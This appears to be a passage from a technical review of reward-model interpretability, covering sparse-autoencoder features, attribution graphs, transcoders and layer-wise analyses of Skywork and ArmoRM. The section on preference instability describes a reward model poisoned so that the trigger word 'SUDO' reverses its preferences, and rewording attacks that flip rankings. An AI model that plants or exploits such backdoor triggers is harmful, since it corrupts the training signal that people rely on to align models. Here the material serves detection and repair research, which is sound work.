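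Another commenter's string counts give the objection some support. In the training data, "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred response in 199, so counting strings would have been enough to suspect a penalty on URLs. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165, a much weaker clue even though that feature has a large effect.

Some biases may be fixable without an SAE. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sorts reward-model failures by whether a linear intervention inside the model can remove them. It reports that a simple correction, which needs little labelled data, reduces biases from spurious correlations without making the scores less accurate.

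### Building the features into the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the error term by making the SAE part of the reward model. They call the design SARM. They first train an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using the last token of each sentence in a web corpus of about a billion tokens. They then discard the decoder and all the later layers, and attach a linear head to the SAE's activations at the last token:

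    r(x, y) = z₁ w₁ + z₂ w₂ + … + z_M w_M

The encoder stays fixed while the lower layers and the head train on 80,000 preference pairs. No norm or later layer comes between the features and the score, so each feature contributes exactly z_i w_i, and these contributions sum to the score with no remainder. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the dictionary has 65,536 features, and at most 192 of them are active for any response.

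GPT-4o described the features from texts that activated them. The table shows four of its descriptions with the head's weights.

| Description | Weight | One text that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | Praise for reusable, modular code |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An offer to answer further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A bar joke about an American, a Brit and a German |
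| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Instructions to delete evidence of hacking |

The signs are sensible, but the descriptions fit only loosely. For example, a response that ends by offering to answer more questions could earn points that the attribution lists under ethical considerations, although such an offer has little to do with ethics. The score is split exactly among the features, so any mistake in the split comes from their names. The lower layers also kept training after the SAE was finished, and without a decoder we can't check whether the features still reconstruct the activations they are computed from.

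To test whether they could control the model's preferences, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while scores for all other responses hardly changed. Changing the weight cannot affect the score when the feature is inactive, so the test mainly shows that the feature is active on the right texts. The comparison group combined the rejected responses to safety prompts with all responses unrelated to safety, which could hide a rise in scores for unsafe responses.

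This design did not reduce SARM's accuracy. The version built on the lower half of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward-model accuracy, compared with 71.8 for the Skywork model used as the example in this report and 66.5 for ArmoRM. The comparison does not include Skywork's later V2 models. SARM's score fell to 68.4 with a randomly initialised encoder of the same size, so the pretrained features helped accuracy. These scores don't measure how well people can interpret the features.

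*SparseRM* also builds a reward model from SAE features, to save labelled data and computation. It finds directions in a language model that reflect preferences, then measures how strongly each response's activations point along them.

### Features that separate preferred from rejected responses

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look for safety features in reward models that they trained from Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. Their SAE has 16,384 features and reads the stream three quarters of the way through the network. They rank each feature by how much more active it is in one kind of response than in the other:

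    s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C)

Here h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are the feature's total activation over all preferred and all rejected responses, and C is a constant that stops rare features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and 32 got a 5. On a separate random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80 percent of the time.

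The formula for s_i measures which features differ between safe and unsafe text, but it includes neither the reward direction nor a gradient. A reward model could represent such a difference without using it in its score. Shi and colleagues say that the model favours one response because feature 1472 is strongly active, but the ranking alone can't support a causal claim.

Feature 1472 ranks first, with s = 0.59, so it is much more active in preferred responses. Yet GPT-4o describes it as representing content that takes part in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, which should be more common in rejected responses. The feature may respond to discussion of harmful topics, including refusals to help with them.

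The features were useful for selecting training data. Shi and colleagues scored each pair of responses by how differently the two activated the 32 features, reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. The table gives the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, after they reversed 5 percent of the labels.

| How they chose the pairs | Safety | Chat |
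|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| SAE features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing the labels of 0.5 percent of the pairs (about 500), selected using SAE features, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1. Deleting the 4 percent of pairs with the lowest feature scores raised safety accuracy to 94.2, compared with 93.0 for random deletion. The features identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety, but testing whether the score also depends on the features would require ablating them.

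### Features that change when the wording changes

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (ICML, 2026) intervenes on features. It starts with pairs of responses that a reward model ranks correctly and reverses the ranking without changing the responses' meaning. One method has GPT-4o reword the tokens with the largest gradients until the preference flips. Another adds a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. A third uses the word "SUDO", which reverses the preferences of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on poisoned data.

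The study trained SAEs on four reward models and used layer 12 to detect rewording. A small classifier took as input the difference in each feature's average activation between the two responses in a pair. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, it distinguished reworded pairs from the originals with 92 to 95 percent accuracy, compared with only 51 to 56 percent when it used the raw activations.

This gap may exaggerate the advantage of readable features. The study averaged the raw activations over the response before classifying them, but it applied the SAE's encoder to each token before averaging, which can preserve information about individual words. And because GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases but not the originals, the classifier could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of whatever reversed the preference.

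Two attempts to undo the reversals provide more direct evidence. Feature steering suppresses the features whose activation rose most after the changes. Residual correction leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a learned weighted sum of the features to its score. The table gives the percentage of reversed preferences that each method restored on the harmlessness data, with steering on raw activations for comparison.

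| Reward model and change | Raw steering | Feature steering | Residual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B, rewording | 8.0 | 29.5 | 20.5 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B, added phrases | 10.3 | 25.2 | 81.3 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 4B, rewording | 28.6 | 44.0 | 33.3 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 4B, added phrases | 40.8 | 60.5 | 95.2 |
| Poisoned 7B, trigger word | 0.8 | 95.1 | 21.3 |

Suppressing features removed almost all of the trigger word's effect, and the poisoned model kept 95.6 percent of its correct preferences on unchanged pairs. In this model, then, a set of features carries the trigger's effect. The effect of rewording was much harder to remove, probably because it is spread over many features. Residual correction often restores more preferences, but it adds a new learned term to the score, so we learn less from it about how the original model computed the score.

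The results also suggest how much an SAE's reconstruction error can reduce accuracy. Feature steering replaces the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction before suppressing any features. For the Qwen model, steering lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0 to between 57.9 and 59.8 in all four combinations of dataset and change. Each combination suppressed a different set of features, so the similar losses probably come mostly from the reconstruction. For the Llama model, accuracy fell from 87.0 to about 81. Dividing the score among SAE features at this layer would therefore miss something that affects the score, especially in the Qwen model.

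The study also traces its features back to the text by adding up their activations at each token. In the poisoned model, this highlights the trigger word and the added phrases, but for rewording the highlighted tokens are more scattered.

### Do ArmoRM's labels describe what its objectives measure?

Researchers can also name features before training instead of afterwards. Wang and colleagues did this with ArmoRM, whose score is a weighted sum of 19 labelled objective scores. The labels help explain a score only if each objective score measures what its label describes.

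An informal audit checked how often each of the 19 objectives scored the preferred response higher. An objective counted as valid if it did so in at least 65 percent of pairs, by a clear and statistically significant margin. Only one objective passed on 800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, while 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 passed on HelpSteer2 pairs whose responses differed in overall quality.

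The auditor then paired HelpSteer2 responses whose human ratings differed by at least two points on one quality and by at most one point on each of the others. The table shows how often the objective for that quality scored the right response higher.

| Objective | Anthropic data | HelpSteer2, overall quality | HelpSteer2, one quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
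| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The verbosity and complexity objectives seem to measure the qualities they are named after, although the complexity result is based on only 35 pairs. The evidence for the other three objectives is weaker. HelpSteer2 is also a fairly easy test, because ArmoRM learned all five objectives from HelpSteer, which used the same rating scales.

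The low figures on Anthropic's data don't show that the labels are wrong. People chose the better response overall, so a verbosity score can be accurate even if they preferred shorter answers. The auditor also took the first 800 pairs instead of a random sample. If most of those pairs came from the harmlessness part, the preferred response would often be a refusal, and an accurate helpfulness score should often favour the rejected response.

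The audit's results for the remaining objectives are unreliable because some of its labels don't exist in the model. It reports on "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", but none of these is among the 19 names that Wang and colleagues list on ArmoRM's model card. The card also lists five objectives for code and several overall quality scores. The five HelpSteer objectives come first on the card and their names match the audit's, but a result it labels "safety" could belong to a different objective.

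Even correct labels may not separate the score into distinct qualities. Across 1,600 responses, the rank correlation was 0.94 between the helpfulness and correctness scores and 0.77 between complexity and verbosity. The objectives' weight vectors are nearly orthogonal, and their similarity explained only 28 percent of the variation in these correlations, so most of the overlap probably comes from the activations that all the objectives share. If an attribution gives 0.1 points to helpfulness and 0.1 to correctness, both contributions may reflect the same quality.

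## Can the paths from tokens to reward be drawn as one graph?

Attributing a score to components, tokens or features produces separate lists, without links between their entries. We may learn that the word "Canberra" contributed 4 points and that a feature for correct answers contributed 3, but not whether the word raised the score by activating that feature. An attribution graph adds these links. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output, and each edge shows how much one node contributes directly to another on one input.

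As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an attribution graph of a reward model's score. Nadaf lists circuit discovery across layers among the problems that reward-lens does not solve. Existing graphs explain language models, usually by tracing the score of a possible next token, but the method needs only one change to trace a reward instead.

### How the graph is built

The first step is to replace each MLP block with a transcoder. An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of features, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation. It takes the block's input x and predicts the block's output from a few active features:

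    z = f( W_enc · x + b_enc )
    MLP(x) = z₁ d₁ + … + z_M d_M + b_dec + err

The function f sets most activations to zero, d_i is the direction that feature i writes to the residual stream, and err is what the transcoder fails to predict. Adding err back makes the modified network return exactly the original output, but only for the input used to compute the error terms.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, then freeze the attention weights and norm scales, as in the frozen pass. They also hold the MLP outputs constant during the backward pass, so that a gradient starting at one node reaches only the nodes that affect it directly. The edge from a source s to a target t is

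    A(s → t) = a_s · ( d_s · J · v_t )

Here a_s is the source's activation, v_t is the direction along which the target reads the residual stream, and J is the frozen linear map from the source's location to the target's, covering every route through attention heads and the residual stream. For a token or an error term, a_s is 1 and d_s is the embedding or the error vector. If the source and target are at the same position and we ignore attention and norms, J drops out, and the edge is the source's activation times a dot product that depends only on the transcoders' weights. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gave this formula.

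One backward pass from a target gives all the edges into it, so a full graph takes one pass per feature plus one for the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features. It reports times ranging from seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

### A three-node example

Suppose the residual stream has a width of 2 and "Canberra" has the embedding (2, 0). An attention head copies half of this vector to the last position, where the end marker's embedding is zero. A transcoder feature at that position reads the stream along (3, 1) and writes along (0, 1). The reward is the dot product of the final stream with (1, 1.5), which includes the final norm's gains and scale. There are no other norms or biases.

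    "Canberra" → feature:   0.5 · (2, 0) · (3, 1)    = 3.0
    feature → reward:       3.0 · (0, 1) · (1, 1.5)  = 4.5
    "Canberra" → reward:    0.5 · (2, 0) · (1, 1.5)  = 1.0

The score is 5.5. All of it comes from "Canberra", with 4.5 points passing through the feature and 1.0 reaching the head through attention alone. If the real MLP block also added (0.5, 0) and the transcoder missed it, the score would be 6.0, and an error node would supply the extra 0.5. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so that 0.5 could not be traced back to a token.

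The edges describe this input and can give wrong predictions for others. Many transcoders use a threshold below which a feature stays off. If the threshold here were 2, halving the embedding of "Canberra" would reduce the feature's input to 1.5 and switch it off. With the final scale still fixed, the 5.5 points would fall to 0.5, not to the 2.75 predicted from the edges.

### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues count about a hundred active features per token and up to millions of edges even for short prompts, so they remove most of the graph before reading it. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

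    B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the example with the error node, the reward's inputs have shares of 0.75 for the feature, 0.17 for "Canberra" and 0.08 for the error. The influence of "Canberra" on the reward is 0.17 directly plus 0.75 through the feature, or 0.92. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98 percent of what remains. For a prompt that asked for an acronym, this left 55 nodes, compared with 236 at a 95 percent threshold.

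Because the algorithm uses absolute values, a feature that lowers the reward by 2 points ranks as high as one that raises it by 2. This suits a reward model, since the reasons for a low score matter as much as those for a high one. But the edges kept after pruning to 80 percent of the influence no longer add up to the score, or necessarily to 80 percent of it. A published reward graph should therefore include the total of the omitted edges.

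Influence in these graphs predicts some causal effects. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the effect on the second feature of removing the first. They also note that tests with frozen attention confirm direct edges almost automatically, so only effects that pass through intermediate features really test the graph. When they applied the same perturbation to the original network and the transcoder version, the responses were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly after that. A reward head takes its input from the residual stream after the last layer, so claims about early features are the least secure.

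### Treating the reward head as a probe

A linear probe is a direction that researchers fit to a network's activations to detect a concept, such as toxicity. Its score has the same form as a reward:

    probe:    S = θ · h^(ℓ)
    reward:   r = (u / ρ) · h_last + b_r

θ is the probe's direction and h^(ℓ) is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. Once we hold the final scale ρ fixed, both scores read the stream along one fixed direction. A graph for a next token starts its backward pass from that token's row of the vocabulary matrix, minus the average row. A probe graph starts from θ at layer ℓ, and a reward graph would start from u/ρ after the last layer. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

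Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built such probe graphs in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* and call the method Concept-Targeted Attribution. Each probe's direction is the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept. For every prompt, they built one graph for the probe and another for the next token, then removed the features that appeared only in the probe graph, only in the token graph, or in both. They used 50 prompts per concept, each at most 60 tokens long. The table gives the average probe score after each removal and, in parentheses, the percentage of prompts whose most likely next token changed.

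| Model and concept | Nothing removed | Probe graph only | Token graph only | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

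For toxicity in Gemma, the two sets of features have almost completely separate effects. Palit and colleagues conclude that a model represents a concept and chooses its next word through separable mechanisms. The shared features complicate this conclusion, because removing them lowered the toxicity score slightly more than removing the probe-only features. For truthfulness, the shared features mattered far more than the probe-only ones.

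The results for Llama-3.2-1B are weaker. Its truthfulness probe was right only 55 percent of the time, and the probe graph had about 11 features of its own, so there was little to remove. For sentiment, removing the probe-only features moved the average score from −0.47 to 2.40. The new score is five times as far from zero, although Palit and colleagues describe the change as a reduction in magnitude.

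Two aspects of the design may also make the separation look cleaner than it is. Gemma's toxicity probe reads layer 22, so removing any token-graph features in later layers could not have affected it. The baseline is an untouched run, but removing several hundred random features might also have changed the next token.

Even so, the experiment shows that the algorithm can start from a direction other than a token's and find features that the score depends on. A reward head is in one way a better target than a probe, because the reward is the network's actual output, while a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

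The two kinds of graph could also be used together. SAFER's safety features were more active in some responses than in others, but that doesn't show whether the reward model used them in its score. Someone could fit a safety probe inside the reward model and build one graph for the probe and another for the reward. If removing the features that appear in both graphs changed both the probe's score and the reward, that would be evidence that the reward depends on the model's representation of safety.

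However, a feature can appear in a graph without representing the concept. The most informative feature for Gemma's sentiment probe appeared in 87 of 100 graphs, but it was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect the type of text. In a reward model, a feature like this could contribute to the baseline score that all responses to a prompt share.

Comparing the graphs of two responses to the same prompt would help separate out that level. Each response needs its own graph because the attention weights, scales and active features differ between responses. To see which features favour which response, one could sum each feature's direct edges to the reward over all positions, then subtract one response's totals from the other's.

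A pair can also reveal features that matter because they are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, which other features suppress when a question is about someone famous. Graphs normally leave out inactive features, so the researchers found these by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Preference data already contain such comparisons.

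### What a reward model would still need

The available transcoders approximate the MLP blocks of language models, and preference training changes those blocks. Reusing a transcoder trained on the original language model would leave the effects of those changes in the error nodes, though they are probably what a reader of the graph most wants to see.

Training new transcoders takes a lot of compute and can require a lot of storage. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later MLP block as well as their own. They estimate that training one for Gemma 2 9B, a model about the size of the Skywork reward model, would take roughly 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU, compared with 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter version. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors report that storing activations from all layers of a 1-billion-parameter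 Llama model for a billion tokens takes over 130 terabytes, though smaller rolling buffers can avoid this. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders.

The training text matters too. A transcoder trained equally on all tokens could have a low average error but still fit the last position badly, and the reward head uses only that position.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains sparse features to capture only the difference between a base model and a fine-tuned one, and builds graphs in which the base model's computation serves just to connect these features. Applied to a reward model, this more targeted approach would show what preference training added, but not how the language model already processed the text.

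Error terms remain a problem even when the transcoder matches the model. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the influence on an 18-layer language model's output they could trace back to tokens. For one short prompt, they traced 61 percent with cross-layer transcoders and 37 percent with a separate transcoder for each layer. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes block the important paths in many cases. Reward models also have to score odd and adversarial responses, so this could happen often.

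At least the size of the gap is easy to measure in a reward graph. Each error node's edge to the reward is measured in points, so a reader can add up these edges and compare the total with the score. Biases need a separate entry, as in the frozen pass. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds graphs for image generators, collects the biases in a constant and leaves it out of the decomposition. Leaving it out would be a poor choice for a single reward, because the constant may be a large part of the score.

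Long responses make the graph hard to read. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model averaged 88 active features per token, so a 500-token response would have about 44,000. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes, but that would still leave more than 4,000. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) keeps graphs of written reasoning compact by tracing only selected tokens and building one graph per sentence. This method can't be applied directly to a reward model, which has only one output for the whole response. Merging the nodes within each sentence might work better, but it would hide which words mattered.

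Like the frozen pass, these graphs don't explain why a head attends where it does. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a question with three options for the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that computation affected the answer by influencing where the model attended.

### Graphs made of neurons

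*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's own MLP neurons as nodes instead of transcoders. Neurons reproduce each block exactly, so there are no error nodes and nothing to train, and the method would work on a reward model's fine-tuned weights as they are. The attribution rule, RelP, combines two methods described earlier. It holds attention weights and norm scales fixed, as the frozen pass does, and gives half the credit to each side of a gated product, as AttnLRP does.

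They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that need a singular or plural verb. They kept the neurons with the largest contributions, replaced the others' activations with their averages, and measured how much of the difference between the two verbs' scores remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, similar to the number of SAE features needed. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they split up the MLP block's output vector, which takes about 100 times as many units as splitting up the activations inside the block.

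For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

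A reward model would need a different cutoff. The method keeps neurons that contribute at least 0.5 percent of the output being explained. That makes little sense for a reward, which can be zero or negative and whose level is partly arbitrary. A threshold of 0.5 percent of the summed absolute contributions would be more stable.

Even a few hundred neurons are hard to interpret by hand, so *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups them automatically. It computes how much each input token contributes to each neuron's activation and how much that activation contributes to each of the five most likely next tokens, then puts neurons that are similar in both respects in the same group. Language models write a description of each group and test it by predicting the contributions from the description alone. On the state-capital questions, the predictions for input tokens had an average correlation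 of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.78 for human-written labels. For output tokens, the correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the human labels.

With a single reward as the output, the output half of this comparison would lose most of its information, because each neuron's effect would be one number and the grouping could only separate neurons that raise the score from neurons that lower it. Using ArmoRM's 19 objectives as outputs would give each neuron 19 effects to compare. The input half should still be useful for long responses, because ADAG takes distant tokens into account. Arora and colleagues found that beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were increasingly insufficient to explain a neuron's activation.

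Using neurons instead of transcoder features may also lose less than it seems. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that in late layers, around half of feature activations came from features that closely match a single neuron. The remaining features varied more between training runs, so a graph built on them depends partly on which run produced the transcoder.

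Transcoders still did better on specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the best-matching unit was most active on that phrase. This was true of 76 percent of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as features, but they were harder to interpret over their full range. A neuron graph of a reward could therefore identify the right units without showing whether they respond to, say, a particular stock apology or to polite language in general.

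## What patterns appear in real reward models?

No full graph of a reward seems to exist yet, but Nadaf ran the simpler tools in reward-lens on two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. Each model scored about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

### Half the difference appears only in the last layers

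For each preference pair, Nadaf used the reward lens to find the crystallisation depth, where the difference between the two responses' scores first reaches half its final value. The table gives the mean depth as a fraction of the network, its standard deviation, and the mean size of the final difference.

| Quality | Skywork depth | Skywork final difference | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM final difference |
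|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

A depth of 0.90 is around layer 29 of 32. Nadaf interprets Skywork's late, similar averages as a sign of a single preference mechanism near the output. Individual pairs vary more than this suggests. Depth cannot exceed 1, so with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.13, some helpfulness pairs must reach the halfway point within about the first three quarters of the network.

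Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more scattered depths to its 19 objectives and its gate. The gate can't be responsible, because the library's averaged direction leaves it out. The size of the final difference may explain more, since ArmoRM's four depths are in the same order as its final differences. If the running difference drifts by 0.02 in the middle layers for reasons unrelated to quality, that drift alone can't take a pair with a final difference of 0.10 past its halfway point of 0.05. But it can easily take a pair with a final difference of 0.02 past 0.01 early on.

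The two models' curves look alike when plotted against depth, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.85 on one representative pair for each of three qualities. These correlations are weak evidence that the curves share a shape, because rising curves usually correlate strongly. For example, a straight line and a fourth-power curve have a correlation of 0.87, even though the line reaches half its height at a depth of 0.50 and the curve at 0.84.

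### The last MLP blocks lead almost every ranking

Nadaf also ranked the components by the absolute size of their contributions to each pair and counted how often each one was in the top ten. The table shows the three most frequent components for each quality, out of 200 pairs. It numbers the layers from 1 to 32, while the paper's labels start at 0.

| Model and quality | First | Second | Third |
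|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, helpfulness | MLP 32 (199) | MLP 31 (196) | MLP 30 (186) |
| Skywork, safety | MLP 32 (198) | MLP 31 (197) | MLP 30 (193) |
| Skywork, correctness | MLP 32 (199) | MLP 31 (195) | MLP 29 (193) |
| ArmoRM, helpfulness | MLP 32 (196) | MLP 31 (139) | MLP 30 (112) |
| ArmoRM, safety | MLP 32 (193) | MLP 13 (139) | Attention 31 (101) |
| ArmoRM, correctness | MLP 32 (192) | MLP 31 (152) | Attention 31 (110) |

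If 65 components were ranked at random, each would make the top ten in about 31 of 200 pairs. The last MLP block can also lead by a wide margin. On one Skywork helpfulness pair, it contributed 5.60 points, compared with 1.90 and 0.91 for the MLP blocks in the two layers before it. ArmoRM's MLP 13, which often ranks highly for safety, is the only component in the table from outside the last four layers.

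In Skywork, any two of the four qualities share nine or ten of their top ten components. In ArmoRM they share six to eight, which Nadaf interprets as different circuits for different qualities. Two random lists would share only one or two, so even ArmoRM's lists are mostly the same. ArmoRM's lists also describe the averaged direction, not the mixture of objectives that the gate produces for a safety prompt or a factual question.

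For each of the four qualities, we can also average the difference between the final vectors of better and worse responses. In Skywork, the cosine similarities between these four average differences range from 0.53 to 0.92. A model with a single reward direction should produce similar differences, because the training loss moves preferred responses along w_r regardless of why people preferred them.

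### How much of the pattern comes from the method

Late blocks probably make large contributions along any direction, because they write larger vectors. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes it as well known that the residual stream grows with depth in transformers that normalise each block's input. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument for why late outputs grow too. If L blocks each add an independent vector of length 1, the stream's length is about √L, or about 8 after 63 blocks. The next block has to write a vector of about that length to overwrite what is there. A vector eight times as long typically has a projection eight times as large onto any fixed direction, including directions unrelated to preference.

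*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports measurements that fit this explanation from Llama 3.1 70B, a model in the same family as Skywork's base. The layers' outputs become much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers, where they grow again. The last MLP blocks may therefore have stood out before any preference training. We could check this by projecting the same outputs onto random directions. If the last MLP block still made the top ten in more than 190 of 200 pairs, we could learn little about reward from its rank. Its 5.60 points would still be part of the score, but they wouldn't show that the block computes which response is better.

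The late rise in the lens has a similar problem, because earlier layers may represent the same information along other directions. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found this in a language model by fitting a separate linear probe at each layer. The probe at layer 2 already predicted the model's preferences with a correlation of about 0.6, but the probes' directions agreed with one another only from about layer 26 onwards. A lens that used the late direction at every layer would have missed much of the early signal.

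The lens also reads only the last token, where the difference normally stays at zero until attention brings in information from the responses. A network could encode an answer's quality at the answer's own tokens in layer 10 but not move that information to the last token until layer 28.

Late layers are not essential for judging responses, since SARM does well with only the lower half of a Llama 3 model. But SARM's layers were trained further, so this doesn't show that Skywork's own middle layers contain a complete judgement.

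### Concept directions

Nadaf also looked for directions for six concepts. For each concept, the library averages the differences between the final vectors of contrasting responses, such as formal and informal ones, and scales the result to length 1. The alignment is the cosine between this direction and w_r. The slope is the change in score per unit of the direction added to the last token's vector.

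| Concept | Skywork alignment | Skywork slope | ArmoRM alignment | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so Skywork's alignments are far above chance. The slopes add almost nothing to them. By default the library adds the vector after the last layer, where only the final norm and the head remain. With v for the concept direction and α for the amount added, the change in score is then

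    Δr ≈ α · (u · v) / ρ(h_last)

For a given response, this is α times the cosine between u and v times a constant that is the same for every concept. In Skywork, dividing each slope by its alignment gives between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts, close to the constant ratio the formula predicts. Almost any direction added at this point would produce a nearly straight line, as long as the addition is small compared with the vector it is added to. The straight line is therefore weaker evidence than Nadaf considers it that the model represents agreement as a linear direction.

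In ArmoRM the same ratio varies from about 0.05 to 0.10, probably because the score goes through the gate and the verbosity correction, while the alignment uses the averaged direction.

The concept names may also be misleading. Confidence and hedging are opposites, yet both have positive alignments of about 0.25 in Skywork. All six directions may share a component that has little to do with their labels, such as answer completeness. Subtracting the average of the six directions from each one would help test this.

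In the library's own tests, Skywork gave lower scores to longer, more confident and more sycophantic versions of a response, even though the verbosity, confidence and agreement directions all have positive alignments. Each test used only two or three pairs. To explain the agreement result, Nadaf suggests that the model rewards agreement on substance but penalises flattery.

Larger tests support only some of these findings. *One Bias After Another* compared concise correct answers to school mathematics questions, averaging 171 words, with verbose correct answers averaging 477. Several recent reward models penalised the verbose answers, sometimes enough to score them below a concise wrong answer. But all five models in that study, including three later Skywork models, scored confident wrong answers above hedged ones.

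### Neurons that track length and style

Another way to locate a preference is to look for neurons whose activation correlates with a measurable property of the response. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, did this for length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. They studied GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma 2, and FsfairX, a larger one built on Llama 3. On 500 examples from RewardBench, they computed the rank correlation between each property and each neuron's activation at the last token. Their neurons include both MLP units and entries of the attention projections.

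For each property, the 500 most positively and 500 most negatively correlated neurons were mostly in early layers, except for word overlap in FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues think this exception may come from summarisation data in FsfairX's training. Most of the neurons for length were in the query projections, while those for the other properties were often in the gates and up-projections of MLP blocks. A query depends only on the residual stream at its own position, so it can reflect the response's length only after an earlier attention block has moved that information to that position.

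To test whether the neurons affect the score, Shinoda and colleagues fixed them at their median activations and used the models to choose the best of several responses to about 60,000 prompts. In GRM, where they changed 1.7 percent of the neurons, the share of pairs in which the chosen response was longer fell from 54.9 to 51.7 percent, and the corresponding share for exclamation marks fell from 67.6 to 61.9 percent. In FsfairX, where they changed only 0.085 percent, the share for length stayed at about 63 percent. The evidence that these neurons affect preferences therefore comes mainly from GRM. The test changed neurons in all layers together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of those in the early layers.

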